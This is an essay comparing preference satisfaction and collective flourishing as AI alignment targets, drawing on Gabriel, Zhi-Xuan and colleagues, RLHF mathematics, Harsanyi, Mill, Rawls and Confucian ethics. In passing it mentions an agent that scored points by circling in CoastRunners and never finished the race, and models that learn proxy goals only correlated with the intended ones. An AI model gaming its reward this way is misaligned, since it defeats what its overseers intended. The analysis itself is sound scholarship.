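# Collective flourishing versus individual preference satisfaction as the target of AI alignment

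## What is an alignment target, and what exactly is being compared?

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act according to human intentions or values. Much of the field grew out of worries about very powerful future machines, but it now also covers chatbots, recommendation feeds and programs that sort job applications. More than a billion people use stand-alone AI systems each month, according to figures cited in *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), so what these systems aim at affects many people outside the laboratory.

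An alignment target is what an AI system should serve or bring about, as distinct from the method used to train it. The usual definition of alignment refers to "human intentions or values", which leaves the target unclear. The phrase could mean whatever a person asks for or what would make that person's life go well, and it could refer to one person or to everyone. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) objects that the standard wording doesn't specify which values count or whose.

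The comparison is between two broad families of alignment target. One, from liberal political thought and economics, is that an AI system should give people what they want. The other is that it should help people live and develop well together. This second view has roots in Confucian and Marxist thought and in the capabilities approach, a framework for judging how people's lives go that the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen pioneered.

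### Choosing a target and hitting it

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, splits alignment into a normative part, deciding which values to build in, and a technical part, building them in so that the system reliably acts on them. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, divide the process into three steps. Someone who hands a task to an AI system has to work out the goal and then convey it, and the system has to turn the goal into the right actions. The alignment target is chosen in the first step, and the other two steps are about achieving it.

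Two of their examples show the difference. Ted builds a program to screen résumés and leaves race out of the training data because he wants the program to be free of racial bias. It still reproduces the old bias through names, addresses and schools. Ted's target was fine, but the program failed to meet it. Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network. Political polarisation rises along with engagement, and Mark keeps using the model. The model did what Mark set it to do, so anyone who dislikes the result must object to the target.

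Choosing a good target does not guarantee that a trained model will follow it. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic describes in detail the values and behaviour it intends for its AI model, Claude, but warns that training is difficult and that the model's behaviour may not match the description. Laukkonen and colleagues describe one way this happens, in which a model learns an internal goal that was only correlated with the intended one during training.

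Gabriel doubts that engineers can solve the technical part of alignment first and load in the values later. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, fits most easily with moral theories that also maximise something. Rights fit less easily, because a right rules out certain trade-offs however large the total gain. Having a system learn values from human behaviour doesn't remove the need to choose, because someone still has to decide whose behaviour it learns from and whether the data should include people who behave badly.

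### Six candidates and one pupil

Gabriel also listed six possible targets, mostly with one person and one AI agent in mind. The differences are easier to see in a small example, where a twelve-year-old types "do question 4" into a tutoring program.

If the target is the child's instructions, the program follows the literal words and may solve question 4 on the wrong worksheet. Gabriel illustrates the danger of literalism with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got his wish, and with an agent that learned to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners by going round in circles collecting points, never finishing the race. If the target is the child's expressed intentions, the program avoids this kind of failure by working out which worksheet the child means and that the teacher expects to see the working. But an intention can be misinformed or plainly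 harmful, and a program that interprets it perfectly will still carry it out.

Revealed preferences are the ones a person's behaviour shows. The program detects that this child skips hints and copies answers, so it starts to offer answers first. Such data are plentiful, and welfare economists have long experience with them, but they are ambiguous because many different sets of goals would explain the same behaviour. Gabriel's deeper objections are to the preferences themselves. People want things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction or because they give too little weight to the future. They also have preferences about how other people should live, some of them malicious. And a person who has had few chances may learn to want little, which philosophers call an adaptive preference. For example, a child who has been bottom of the class for years may ask for answers because she no longer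 expects to understand them.

So perhaps the program should aim at informed preferences, meaning what the child would want if she were rational and knew the facts, including how much of next year's algebra depends on this year's fractions. She might then ask for a hint. But the program would no longer just observe what she wants, because somebody would have to design the correction to her preferences. And on David Hume's view of reason, which Gabriel cites, a person can be fully informed, reason faultlessly, and still want something cruel or self-destructive.

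The remaining candidates depend less on what the child wants. A program that serves her interest, or well-being, does what is objectively best for her. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about this than one might expect, because health, security, education, relationships and autonomy appear in most accounts of well-being. But stealing may be in someone's interest too, and a list of one person's interests contains no rule for weighing them against another's. A program that serves values does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines that. It might refuse to write an essay for the child to hand in as her own, because that would be unfair to her classmates.

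Gabriel prefers values as the alignment target, in the form of principles that let users direct the system within certain limits, and thinks the hard part is finding principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel (2025) similarly argues that neither alignment with human intentions nor the rule that AI should be "helpful, honest and harmless" gives enough guidance to a system that works in many domains and among several parties.

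### What is good for a person

A person's own will sets the standard for their instructions, intentions and preferences, but not for their interests. Defining interests requires answering an old question about what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers usually sort the answers into three theories, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry explains along with their hard cases.

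Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Robert Nozick challenged this view by imagining an experience machine that would give a person any experiences she liked for the rest of her life, without her knowing she was in it. Many people would refuse to plug in, apparently because they want to write a novel, not just have the experience of writing one.

Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled. Economists call the same idea preference satisfaction. A person's preference is satisfied when what she ranks higher happens, whether or not she feels pleased. The theory is dominant today because of welfare economists, who found pleasure hard to measure and choices easy to observe. A hard case for the theory is John Rawls's brilliant mathematician who, knowing all her options, wants above all to count the blades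 of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some readers accept that counting grass would then be the best life for her, but others can't.

Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people, but not because people enjoy or want them. Critics find this view elitist. Flourishing fits mainly within this view, since it means living and developing well by a standard that does not depend only on what the person currently wants.

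Sources differ on whether informed preferences belong with wanting or with flourishing. PhilPapers' *Well-Being* defines a theory as subjective if a thing is good for someone only when she has a favourable attitude to it, or would have one under idealised conditions. That definition puts informed preferences with wanting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry is stricter. Suppose a child would want a hint if she were fully informed but does not want one now. On its view, giving her the hint satisfies no desire that she has, and anyone who calls it a benefit has adopted an objective theory and is using desires as evidence of what is good for her. The distinction matters in practice because a company whose tutor withholds answers, on the ground that an informed child would prefer hints, can say that it satisfies preferences while giving the child nothing she asked for.

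An objective theory of the good doesn't give anyone permission to impose it. A person can hold a highly élitist view of the good life and still support a strict ban on interference, or can count autonomy among the goods. Laukkonen and colleagues take roughly this approach. They want AI to support flourishing, but they leave users and communities to decide what the system should pursue and would let a person choose a plain instruction-follower instead.

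### Two questions in one title

Comparing collective flourishing with individual preference satisfaction involves two choices: whether the target is what people want or what is good for them (the standard), and whether it concerns one person or many (the coverage).

Whom an alignment target covers and what standard it uses can vary independently. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises preferentism, the view that preferences adequately represent human values and that AI should satisfy them. It describes preferentism as having one thesis for a single person, whose preferences the system should match, and another for many people, whose preferences it should aggregate, or combine into one ranking or score. The second thesis covers more people but still uses preferences as the standard. Korinek and Balwit also distinguish targets by coverage, separating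 direct alignment with the goals of whoever operates a system from social alignment, which takes in everyone the system affects. With two options each, coverage and standard combine to give four possible targets.

| | What people want | What is good for them |
|---|---|---|
| **One person** | A video feed that learns what one viewer clicks on and shows more of it | A coaching app that steers one user toward sleep and exercise, even on evenings when the user would rather keep scrolling |
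| **Many people** | A chatbot whose developer trains it on the pooled ratings of thousands of people | A planning system that a city judges by whether its residents can reach a doctor, read, and take part in local life |

The title compares the top left cell with the bottom right one and leaves out the other two, which makes it easy to misdiagnose a fault. Korinek and Balwit treat Mark's polarising feed as a failure of coverage, because it served its operator while harming the rest of society. One repair would be to count more people's preferences, including those of people who would rather not live in a polarised country. Another critic might say that clicks are a bad guide to what is good even for the person clicking. Both criticisms could be right, but counting more people's preferences would not fix the second problem.

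Pooled ratings are collective but still rest on preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model toward the answers that human raters prefer. There may be thousands of raters, but the process doesn't require anyone to ask what is good for them. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper, criticizes RLHF for relying on preferences. It argues that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences frequently drive societies toward dysfunction, so AI should aim at competence within limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. That is a sweeping claim about history. Whether or not it is right, the paper objects to using preferences as the standard, so a larger or more representative group of raters would not answer the objection.

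The capabilities approach belongs in the bottom right cell. Its users judge both individual lives and whole societies by what people can actually do and be, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Capability Approach* (2011) explains. Yet they treat each person as an end. Literacy matters for the sake of each person, so a high national rate does not excuse a village where girls can't go to school. This is ethical individualism, the view that only individual persons matter in the end, even when the target covers a whole society.

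Other traditions include relationships between people in the target itself. Gabriel mentions, among possible principles for AI, an ethic of mutual recognition and collective bonds, close to the southern African idea of Ubuntu, which holds that a person is a person through other persons. "Collective flourishing" can therefore mean some combination of how well each member's life goes, or it can also include the quality of their relationships. An ethical individualist may agree that people need one another badly, and that one friend's life goes worse when the other's does, but she denies that the friendship has a moral claim of its own beyond those of the two friends.

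### A tutor for a million pupils

In a hypothetical but realistic extension of the example, a whole school system adopts the twelve-year-old's tutoring program, and a million pupils use it. Many of them want finished answers, and a minority wants to be taught in its own language. Whether the tutor did them any good will become clear only in twenty years, when they are adults with jobs and children.

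A tutor that matches each pupil's preferences gives her answers in the language she picks. A single tutor that follows pooled ratings also gives answers, but probably in the majority's language, unless whoever pools the ratings gives the minority extra weight. So if both targets are based on preferences, the minority may well do better under the individual target than under the collective one. A tutor that serves each pupil's own good makes her practise. One that serves the flourishing of the whole generation also makes pupils practise, but its designers must take a view on language as well. A common language may help the pupils live together later, but losing the smaller one may destroy something its speakers can't replace.

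Several tests show how the targets differ. The first is about consent, meaning who has to agree to the tutor's target (pupils, parents or the public) and what counts as agreeing. The second is about paternalism, which is interference with a person's choice, without her consent, for her own good. Here the question is when the tutor may hold back an answer that a pupil has asked for. The third is about minority interests, and concerns what happens to pupils who want or need something that most of the others don't. The fourth is about the long run, and compares pupils' satisfaction this week with how they fare as adults.

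The last test concerns specification error, a difference between the target the designers had in mind and the one that someone wrote down or the system learned. Developers can't measure a good education directly, so the tutor will have to use a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as a star rating or a test score, and the proxy will have some error. The test is how much damage a given error does and whether anyone discovers it before the twenty years are up.

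## How does an AI system aim at satisfying preferences, and why choose that?

An AI system that learns by maximising reward needs that reward as a number, but people's preferences aren't numbers. Developers who target preference satisfaction borrow a method from economics for converting preferences into numbers. Each step of the method assumes something about people, and much of the dispute over preferentism is about those assumptions.

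### From a ranking to a number

A pupil might prefer a finished answer to a hint, and a hint to no help. This ranking doesn't show how far apart the three outcomes are in value to her. To measure that, we can assign the finished answer a value of 1 and no help a value of 0, then offer her a choice between a certain hint and a gamble that gives her the finished answer with probability p and no help otherwise. If she finds the two equally good when p is 0.6, the hint has a value of 0.6. These three values make up her utility function.

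In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a utility function exists for anyone whose preferences meet four conditions. She can rank any two options (completeness). If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C (transitivity). Her preferences shift smoothly as probabilities change (continuity). Mixing the same chance of some third outcome into both options doesn't change her preference between them (independence). Such a person chooses as if to maximise expected utility, the average utility of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is.

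Real pupils get tired and misclick, so AI researchers usually allow for noise. In the most common model, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set out, the probability that someone picks an option c depends on its expected utility like this:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

E[U(c)] is the expected utility of c, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose the finished answer beats the hint by one unit of utility. With β at 0, the pupil picks at random. With β at 1, she picks the finished answer 73% of the time, and with β at 5, more than 99% of the time. From her choices we can infer only β multiplied by the utility gap, so a careless pupil with a strong preference can make the same choices as a careful one with a weak preference.

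Researchers can also use the formula in reverse to infer the utilities that would explain a set of choices. Inverse reinforcement learning is based on this idea. As Gabriel explains, the system extracts a reward function from examples of behaviour. RLHF does something similar with people's comparisons of answers.

### One comparison in numbers

In RLHF, a model writes two answers to the same prompt and a rater picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a single score that predicts such choices. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of an online course on RLHF, derives the standard formula. If the answers score r(A) and r(B), the probability that the rater prefers A is

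1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

which is the noisy-choice formula for two options, with β absorbed into the scores.

Suppose the prompt is "do question 4". Answer A is the finished solution, which the untrained reward model scores at 1.0, and answer B is a hint, which it scores at 0.5. The gap of 0.5 gives a predicted probability of 62% that the rater will pick A. If she does, the training loss, which measures how bad the prediction was, is the negative logarithm of 0.62, or about 0.47. This calculation uses her choice but not her reasons for it. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss, which pushes the two scores apart. If they reach 1.4 and 0.2, the predicted probability rises to 77% and the loss falls to 0.26. If she had picked the hint instead, the initial loss would have been 0.97, and training would have raised B's score relative to A's.

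The developer then trains the tutor to write answers that score well, minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If the tutor can give only these two answers and starts out giving each half the time, then with a penalty weight of 1 its best strategy is to give the finished solution 77% of the time, which is how often the rater is predicted to choose it. With a weight of 0.2, the figure is 99.8%. A moderate preference among raters can therefore become something the tutor does almost every time. Pupils with unusual wants have reason to worry, because the formula also treats disagreement between raters as noise.

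### How much current training still depends on preferences

Developers now use RLHF alongside other methods in post-training, the stage in which they shape a model that has already learned to predict text. In mathematics and coding, they can often check an answer automatically and reward the model for being right. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that developers must still decide what to reward, since they may also care about style or length.

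Where no such check exists, many developers use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another AI model uses to score an answer. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert gives the example of a request for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. The rubric requires exactly five, each from a different culture and period, and gives credit for engaging language. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes replacing conventional reward models, which need extensive human annotation, with rubrics and a model that reasons as it scores. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds that Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3 were also trained with rubric-like criteria, although the companies document them only in part.

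Developers who still train on comparisons often have an AI model make them. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs between $1 and $10 or more, against less than a cent for an AI one, and describes AI feedback as the default. Yet leading companies still use human preference data and treat it as a competitive advantage. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown. Human comparisons also help companies test their models. Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* that Arena, which runs a public site where people vote between two models' answers, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within roughly eight months of launching a testing service for businesses.

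*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces both RLHF and AI feedback to the economists' theory of revealed preference. That seems right when users make the comparisons, but it fits less well when an AI judge applies a written principle, because then no person's choice reveals a preference. A rubric for the tutor might give points for making the pupil attempt the first step herself, which reflects the rubric writer's view of good teaching, whether or not any pupil shares it. Another rubric might reward whatever keeps pupils happy. The newer methods have made training less dependent on users' preferences, but they do not commit anyone to aiming at flourishing instead.

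### A machine that has to find out

RLHF usually fixes the scores before the model optimises them, whereas the computer scientist Stuart Russell wants machines that keep learning what people want while they act. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he proposed that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what those are, and that it should treat human behaviour as evidence about them. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues had already formalised the idea in 2016 as what researchers now call an assistance game, in which a person and a machine play as partners. Both receive the same payoff, the person's utility, but only the person knows what it is.

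A machine that is uncertain about a person's preferences has a reason to ask. Suppose the tutor could rewrite a pupil's essay plan. It estimates a 70% chance that she would value the change at +4 and a 30% chance that she would value it at −6. Leaving the plan alone is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of 1.0. If the tutor asks first, and she agrees only when the change is good for her, the expected value is 0.7 × 4, or 2.8. So the tutor does better by giving her a veto, even though nobody programmed it to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues later used the same reasoning to show when a machine would let a person switch it off.

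The result depends on the pupil knowing what she prefers. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 2.8 − 4.6e, and when e is above about 39%, the tutor does better by going ahead without asking. A tutor that is certain of her preferences also gains nothing by asking. An assistance game therefore protects a person's say only while the machine is uncertain about her preferences and her judgement is reasonably good.

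### Adding people up

With many people, somebody has to combine their utilities. The classic argument for adding them comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who published it in 1955. Applied to AI, it assumes that every person's preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, that the AI's do too, and that everyone agrees on the probabilities. It also assumes that the AI follows any unanimous verdict, so that if everyone prefers x to y, or is indifferent between them, so is the AI. Harsanyi proved that the AI's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the individual ones:

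U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

An example with two pupils, Ana and Ben, shows why. In one outcome Ana gets a utility of 1 and Ben gets 0, and in another it is the reverse. A coin toss between these outcomes gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5. The AI maximises expected utility, so it must value the toss halfway between its values for the two outcomes. It also follows unanimity, so it must value the toss the same as an outcome that gives each pupil 0.5 for certain, because both pupils are indifferent between them. Its valuation is therefore linear in their utilities, and a valuation that is linear everywhere is a weighted sum.

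The theorem doesn't determine the weights, but Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal. He imagined someone choosing a society without knowing which of its members they would be, with an equal chance of being each. A rational chooser would pick the society with the highest average utility. But averaging requires a common scale for Ana's and Ben's utilities, and their choices alone can't establish one because each utility function has an arbitrary zero and unit. Also, with equal weights, giving Ana all of the benefit scores the same as splitting it evenly, as long as total utility is the same.

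### The liberal case

The oldest reason for a developer to aim at satisfying preferences is that people know their own lives best. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that even the most ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Outsiders who overrule her have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false, or true in general but wrong for her. A nurse of fifty who asks a chatbot how to change careers knows how her back feels after a night shift and how much risk her family can stand, while the company behind the chatbot does not. Evidence that people often choose badly doesn't refute Mill's argument, as long as others would usually choose worse for them. A company with years of data might predict her next click better than she could, but it couldn't tell from that prediction whether the click was worth her time.

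Another reason to serve the preferences people already have is that the firm that builds an AI system then does not decide what is good for its users. People disagree about religion, work, family and pleasure, and liberals think that officials should not use their power to favour one way of life over another. The philosopher John Rawls argued that the basic terms of a society should be ones that citizens with very different beliefs can all accept. A similar concern applies to a firm whose chatbot talks to hundreds of millions of people, because it has some of the reach of a state but is not elected. It also has a product to sell, so if it defines what is good for its users, it may conclude that they need more of that product.

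Another reason to satisfy people's preferences is that they can learn from their mistakes. Mill thought human judgement deserved trust only because people can correct their errors through discussion and experience. A student who picks the wrong course finds out by taking it and can switch. If an official or a machine picks it for her, she still takes it, but somebody else must notice the mistake and care enough to fix it. This is a good argument for leaving choices open, but a weaker one for granting every wish, because some choices are irreversible and a flattering chatbot can spoil the discussion that correction depends on.

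Neither Mill nor Rawls fully supports preferentism, however. Mill exempted children from the principle of liberty, so it doesn't cover the twelve-year-old with her worksheet. He also valued choosing partly because it develops a person's faculties, which is closer to flourishing than to satisfaction. Rawls, though a liberal, explicitly declined to make preference satisfaction the measure of justice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he instead used people's shares of primary goods, such as liberties, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect, which are useful for almost any plan of life. A sum of satisfactions would give weight to the pleasure some people take in discriminating against others, and it would let large gains for some make up for losses to others. Rawls too asked what people would choose without knowing their place in society, but he denied that they had any basis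 for assuming equal chances of occupying each place, and concluded that they would protect the worst-off position.

Of the three, only Harsanyi holds that the ultimate test of what is good for a person must be her own wants and preferences. The liberal case gives stronger support to a person's right to choose than to preference satisfaction as the measure of how well an AI system has done.

### Four theses and their critics

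Zhi-Xuan and colleagues divide preferentism into four theses, two about rationality and two about alignment. They regard these as a cluster, so a preferentist can give up one and keep the rest.

One thesis is that people behave roughly as if they were maximising a utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that human errors are systematic rather than random. For instance, the wording of a choice can change the answer. Sometimes people have no ranking at all, as when choosing between staying in a democracy at the risk of severe poverty and emigrating to material security without political freedom. Lambert similarly thinks that essentially none of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions hold for raters, whose preferences drift even while they are labelling. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites a study of two experiments in which about half the participants made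 choices that standard models of rational preference can't explain.

A preferentist can accept all this and ask for better models. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour one that explains mistakes by limited time and attention, and it still infers what people want. Software can also record that a person has no ranking instead of inventing one. But these changes don't address their objection that a ranking leaves out reasons. If the tutor learns only that a pupil chose the finished answer, it can't tell whether she was in a hurry or has given up on mathematics, and she would need different help the following week in each case. The tutor could ask her, but then it would be relying on her reasons as well as her ranking.

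The next thesis is that rational agents maximise expected utility and that AI systems should too. The usual argument for it is the money pump. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with the option she started with and less money. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that this doesn't apply to someone who merely has no ranking between some options, because she can avoid such losses by never accepting something worse than an option she has already turned down. They also object that the theory doesn't restrict which preferences are acceptable, so it counts a sadist with perfectly consistent preferences as rational.

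Liberals may welcome this, since they didn't want a theory of rationality to rank ways of life. An AI tutor can also serve a pupil's preferences without maximising expected utility itself, so the preferentist loses little by dropping the thesis when there is only one user. With many users the loss is greater, because Harsanyi's proof requires both the people and the AI to have complete preferences. Without them, the argument for adding utilities fails as it stands.

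The single-person alignment thesis holds that an AI system should match its user's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that preferences vary with context and the people around us, and change over a lifetime. A rater who judges how well an answer follows instructions is also not judging what would be good for the user overall. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) adds that RLHF treats deep moral commitments and passing tastes the same way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather hold an assistant to standards for a good assistant that the people concerned would negotiate.

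The best reply here is to aim at informed preferences. A developer can try to separate what a pupil wants from what she believes. Suppose she asks for finished answers because she wrongly thinks the exam covers only this worksheet. The tutor infers that her goal is to pass and works out what she would choose if she knew what the exam covers. Harsanyi similarly held that a person's "true" preferences are those she would have with all the relevant facts, careful reasoning and a clear head. Even critics of preference satisfaction rely on this idea. *Position* defends its minimum standards as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want.

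Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept informed preferences as a partial solution, for cases where people change their minds because they learn something. But preferences may also drift, or change when someone adopts a new way of life, and then neither the old preferences nor the new ones are better informed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the related problem that people have preferences at several levels, from what they want tonight to lifelong commitments, and it is unclear which level should have authority.

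In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, made the most ambitious proposal of this kind, called coherent extrapolated volition. An AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up closer together and were more the people they wished to be. It would act where those wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. This answers the objection that preferentism would make today's ignorance and prejudice permanent. But nobody knows how to compute it, and people might end up wanting different things depending on what they learned first.

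Extrapolation also gives up much of what made preferences attractive to liberals. The person is no longer the judge, and it is hard for her to correct a prediction about her wiser self when the developer can attribute her objections to ignorance. A more modest version uses the prediction only to decide what to tell her. The tutor, for example, tells her what the exam really covers, and then she chooses. This preserves the liberal case for preferences, but the system will sometimes satisfy a preference that is still mistaken.

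The last thesis is that a system serving many people should satisfy their aggregate preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of asking users whether they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories. Most might say yes, but their combined answers would show only what they enjoy, not whether the model should exist given the law and the writers' claims. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that comparing one person's utility with another's requires a further moral judgement, that no planner could compute the optimum for all of humanity, and that an AI built to try would concentrate immense power.

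Those are strong reasons against building a single machine to optimise everyone's summed preferences, but weaker reasons against using preferences as the measure of success. Someone who uses that measure can still favour markets, rights and vetoes because they satisfy people's preferences better than central planning does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that everyone might, on reflection, prefer a policy that gives copyright holders a veto. Negotiating a rule also still requires weighing one person's preferences against another's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do this when they say they think one person's wish to avoid severe illness should outweigh another's wish to avoid the inconvenience of a mask.

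Malicious preferences are a harder problem for the preferentist. Harsanyi wanted to leave sadism, envy and resentment out of the sum of preferences. Most people would agree, but a sadist's preference is as real as anyone else's, so the decision to exclude it has to rest on something other than the preferences being summed.

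## What do Confucian thinkers count as a good shared life?

Confucian thinkers have a standard for judging wants like the sadist's, and they would apply it to the sadist's upbringing, long before anyone adds up preferences. Confucius (551–479 BCE) was a teacher whose sayings and conversations survive in a short book called the *Analects*. They don't formally define a good life, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Ethics*, the *dao*, the way human beings ought to live, has roughly the role that flourishing has in ancient Greek ethics.

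### Humaneness, ritual, learning and harmony

Before Confucius, *ren* referred to something like the strong and handsome look of an aristocrat. In the *Analects* it is a moral excellence that anyone can reach. Confucius sometimes uses the word for the whole of virtue and sometimes, as in 12.22, only for caring for others. "Humaneness" is a tolerable translation of both senses.

Ritual propriety, or *li*, covers funerals and court protocol, but also how to greet a neighbour in mourning. *Analects* 1.15 compares shaping one's character to cutting bone and polishing jade, and ritual is one way to do that shaping. In 9.3 Confucius accepts a cheaper silk cap in place of the traditional linen one. But he still bows before climbing the steps to the ruler's dais, even though others now bow at the top, because bowing afterwards presumes permission to go up. In this passage, ritual matters because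 of the attitude it expresses. In 12.1, however, he tells his favourite student that *ren* consists in restraining oneself and returning to the rites, and scholars still disagree about how to reconcile the two passages. The disagreement matters for chatbots because a machine without attitudes has nothing to express if ritual only expresses respect, but it might at least help people keep up the practice if the practice itself improves them.

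Self-cultivation is the lifelong work of becoming humane. Mencius (372–289 BCE) thought people are born with the seeds of virtue and must grow them, while Xunzi, a later Confucian, thought people naturally compete and must learn to be good. Chenyang Li (2017) points out in *Education as a Human Right* that both therefore stressed education. Mencius told the duke of Teng to establish schools so that people would understand human relationships (3A3). He also listed five ways of teaching, only one of which is answering the student's questions (7A40). Confucius once told an over-eager student to consult his father and elder brother before acting on a lesson, and told a timid one to act on it at once (*Analects* 11.22). He was adapting his advice to each student's faults, whereas a recommendation feed adapts to each user's tastes.

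Early writers explained harmony, *he*, through cooking and music. Chenyang Li (2008), in *The Philosophy of Harmony in Classical Confucianism*, quotes the minister Yan Zi, who compared harmony to a soup in which the cook balances vinegar, salt and plum against fish and meat, adding what is lacking and reducing what is too strong. In *Analects* 13.23, Confucius applies the idea to people, saying that the *junzi*, or exemplary person, harmonises without seeking sameness, while the petty person seeks sameness without harmonising. Xunzi calls it fawning to get along with others by joining in their wickedness.

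Chenyang Li describes harmony as a creative tension between different parties, which limits each of them and also gives each the most room to flourish. A chatbot that agrees with everyone would fail this test, and so would a tutor that gives every pupil whatever most raters prefer. How much dissent a real society would allow in the name of harmony is a separate question.

This distinction is easy to lose when Confucian values are reduced to labels for a model. *PICACO* (2025), which presents a method for making language models respect several values at once, represents Confucianism by benevolence, conformity, tradition and security, four labels from a standard psychological list. Conformity covers some of what ritual involves, but none of the four labels would reward a model for disagreeing with someone well, which is half of the ideal in *Analects* 13.23.

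### Daughters before choosers

Harsanyi's formula gives each person a utility function and connects people only by adding those functions together. If Ana cares about Ben, his welfare counts in her function as one more thing she wants. Confucians would say this gets the order wrong, because Ana was somebody's daughter before she wanted anything, and being that particular mother's daughter can be part of who she is. The relationship shaped many of her wants, and it gives her reasons to change some of them. On this view, people become most fully persons through relationships of mutual care and respect, so we can't list what each person wants in isolation and then look for the best total.

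*Analects* 13.18 shows how much family roles can demand. A governor tells Confucius about a man so upright that he reported his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replies that in his village, uprightness means that fathers and sons cover up for each other. A utilitarian would give the father, the son and the sheep's owner equal weight, whereas Confucius thinks being a son changes what the man should do. He doesn't say whether this holds for worse crimes, or whether the family should compensate the owner.

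### Chan's good life, with rights in reserve

The political philosopher Joseph Chan has tried to turn these ideas into a theory for modern states. His *Confucian Perfectionism* (2014) describes the good life as one of material well-being, moral self-cultivation and virtuous relationships, with sagehood as the highest good. Steven Wall, reviewing the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that Chan's perfectionism is "moderate". Officials may promote Confucian values, but they must argue for each one on grounds that don't require anyone to accept Confucianism as a whole.

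Chan keeps most liberal institutions but justifies them differently. He supports elections because they help government serve people and win their willing acceptance, not because everyone deserves an equal say. He adds personal autonomy, which was not part of the traditional ideal, because people who move around and meet many ways of life need to choose well.

Chan calls human rights a "fallback apparatus". People in virtuous relationships would not need to invoke rights, but rights protect the vulnerable when those relationships fail. Similarly, siblings who get on can divide an inheritance without lawyers, but they need the law if one of them cheats. Chan's short list of rights includes freedom from torture and arbitrary arrest, equality before the law, a fair trial and freedom of assembly.

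Wall objects that if an ideal society has no need of these rights, people don't hold them simply because they are human. Chenyang Li agrees that the rights are a fallback but finds the list liberal and hardly Confucian, since it leaves out education. Chan thinks courts can enforce civil rights more easily than social ones. Li responds by citing a 1993 case in which Minnesota's supreme court treated education as a fundamental right under the state's constitution.

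An AI designer could copy the two layers. The tutor would aim at the pupil's development, and the pupil or a parent could always demand a plain answer, ask for a human teacher or leave. Chan reserves rights as a fallback for when good relationships break down, but a company and its users may never have had a good relationship, so these rights would probably have to apply from the first day.

Wall also worries that words like "benevolence" and "harmony" mean too little to guide anyone once they lose the tradition that gave them content. This seems right, and the problem is worse for AI, because a model told to "promote harmony" has to get the meaning from somewhere, and the word has also been a slogan of the Chinese government. In *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, Di Toro (2026) reports that Chinese norms for AI published in 2021 call for "human–computer harmony and friendliness".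 Dellios and Ferguson, in *The Confucian Counsellor*, warn of a rival, "Legalist" kind of AI that harmonises society artificially to control it.

### Roles and rank

Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont think the usual theories of virtue still start from the wrong idea of a person. *The Confucian Matador* (Williams, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) summarises their role ethics as the view that people are bearers of roles before they are holders of rights. Being a parent or a colleague determines what someone owes and what counts as doing it well. Chan can ask how much well-being or virtue each person has, which leaves room for ethical individualism, but Ames and Rosemont don't recognise a person apart from her roles who could have either. Chenyang Li focuses on how well different parts work together, whether within one person, a family, a state or the natural world. Li's approach makes it possible to criticise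 a role even when everyone performs it perfectly.

Some traditional Confucian roles need criticism. Of the five classical relationships, only friendship is between equals. The others are between ruler and minister, father and son, husband and wife, and older and younger brother. The *Book of Rites* says wives should be deferential, but Li thinks marriage should now be an equal partnership. In *Just Hierarchy* (2020), Daniel Bell and Wang Pei reject ranking by race, sex or birth but defend other hierarchies that serve good purposes. In *Angle Reviews Bell and Wang, Just Hierarchy*, Angle prefers the terms "humane" or "harmonious" hierarchy and would base it on care and reciprocity.

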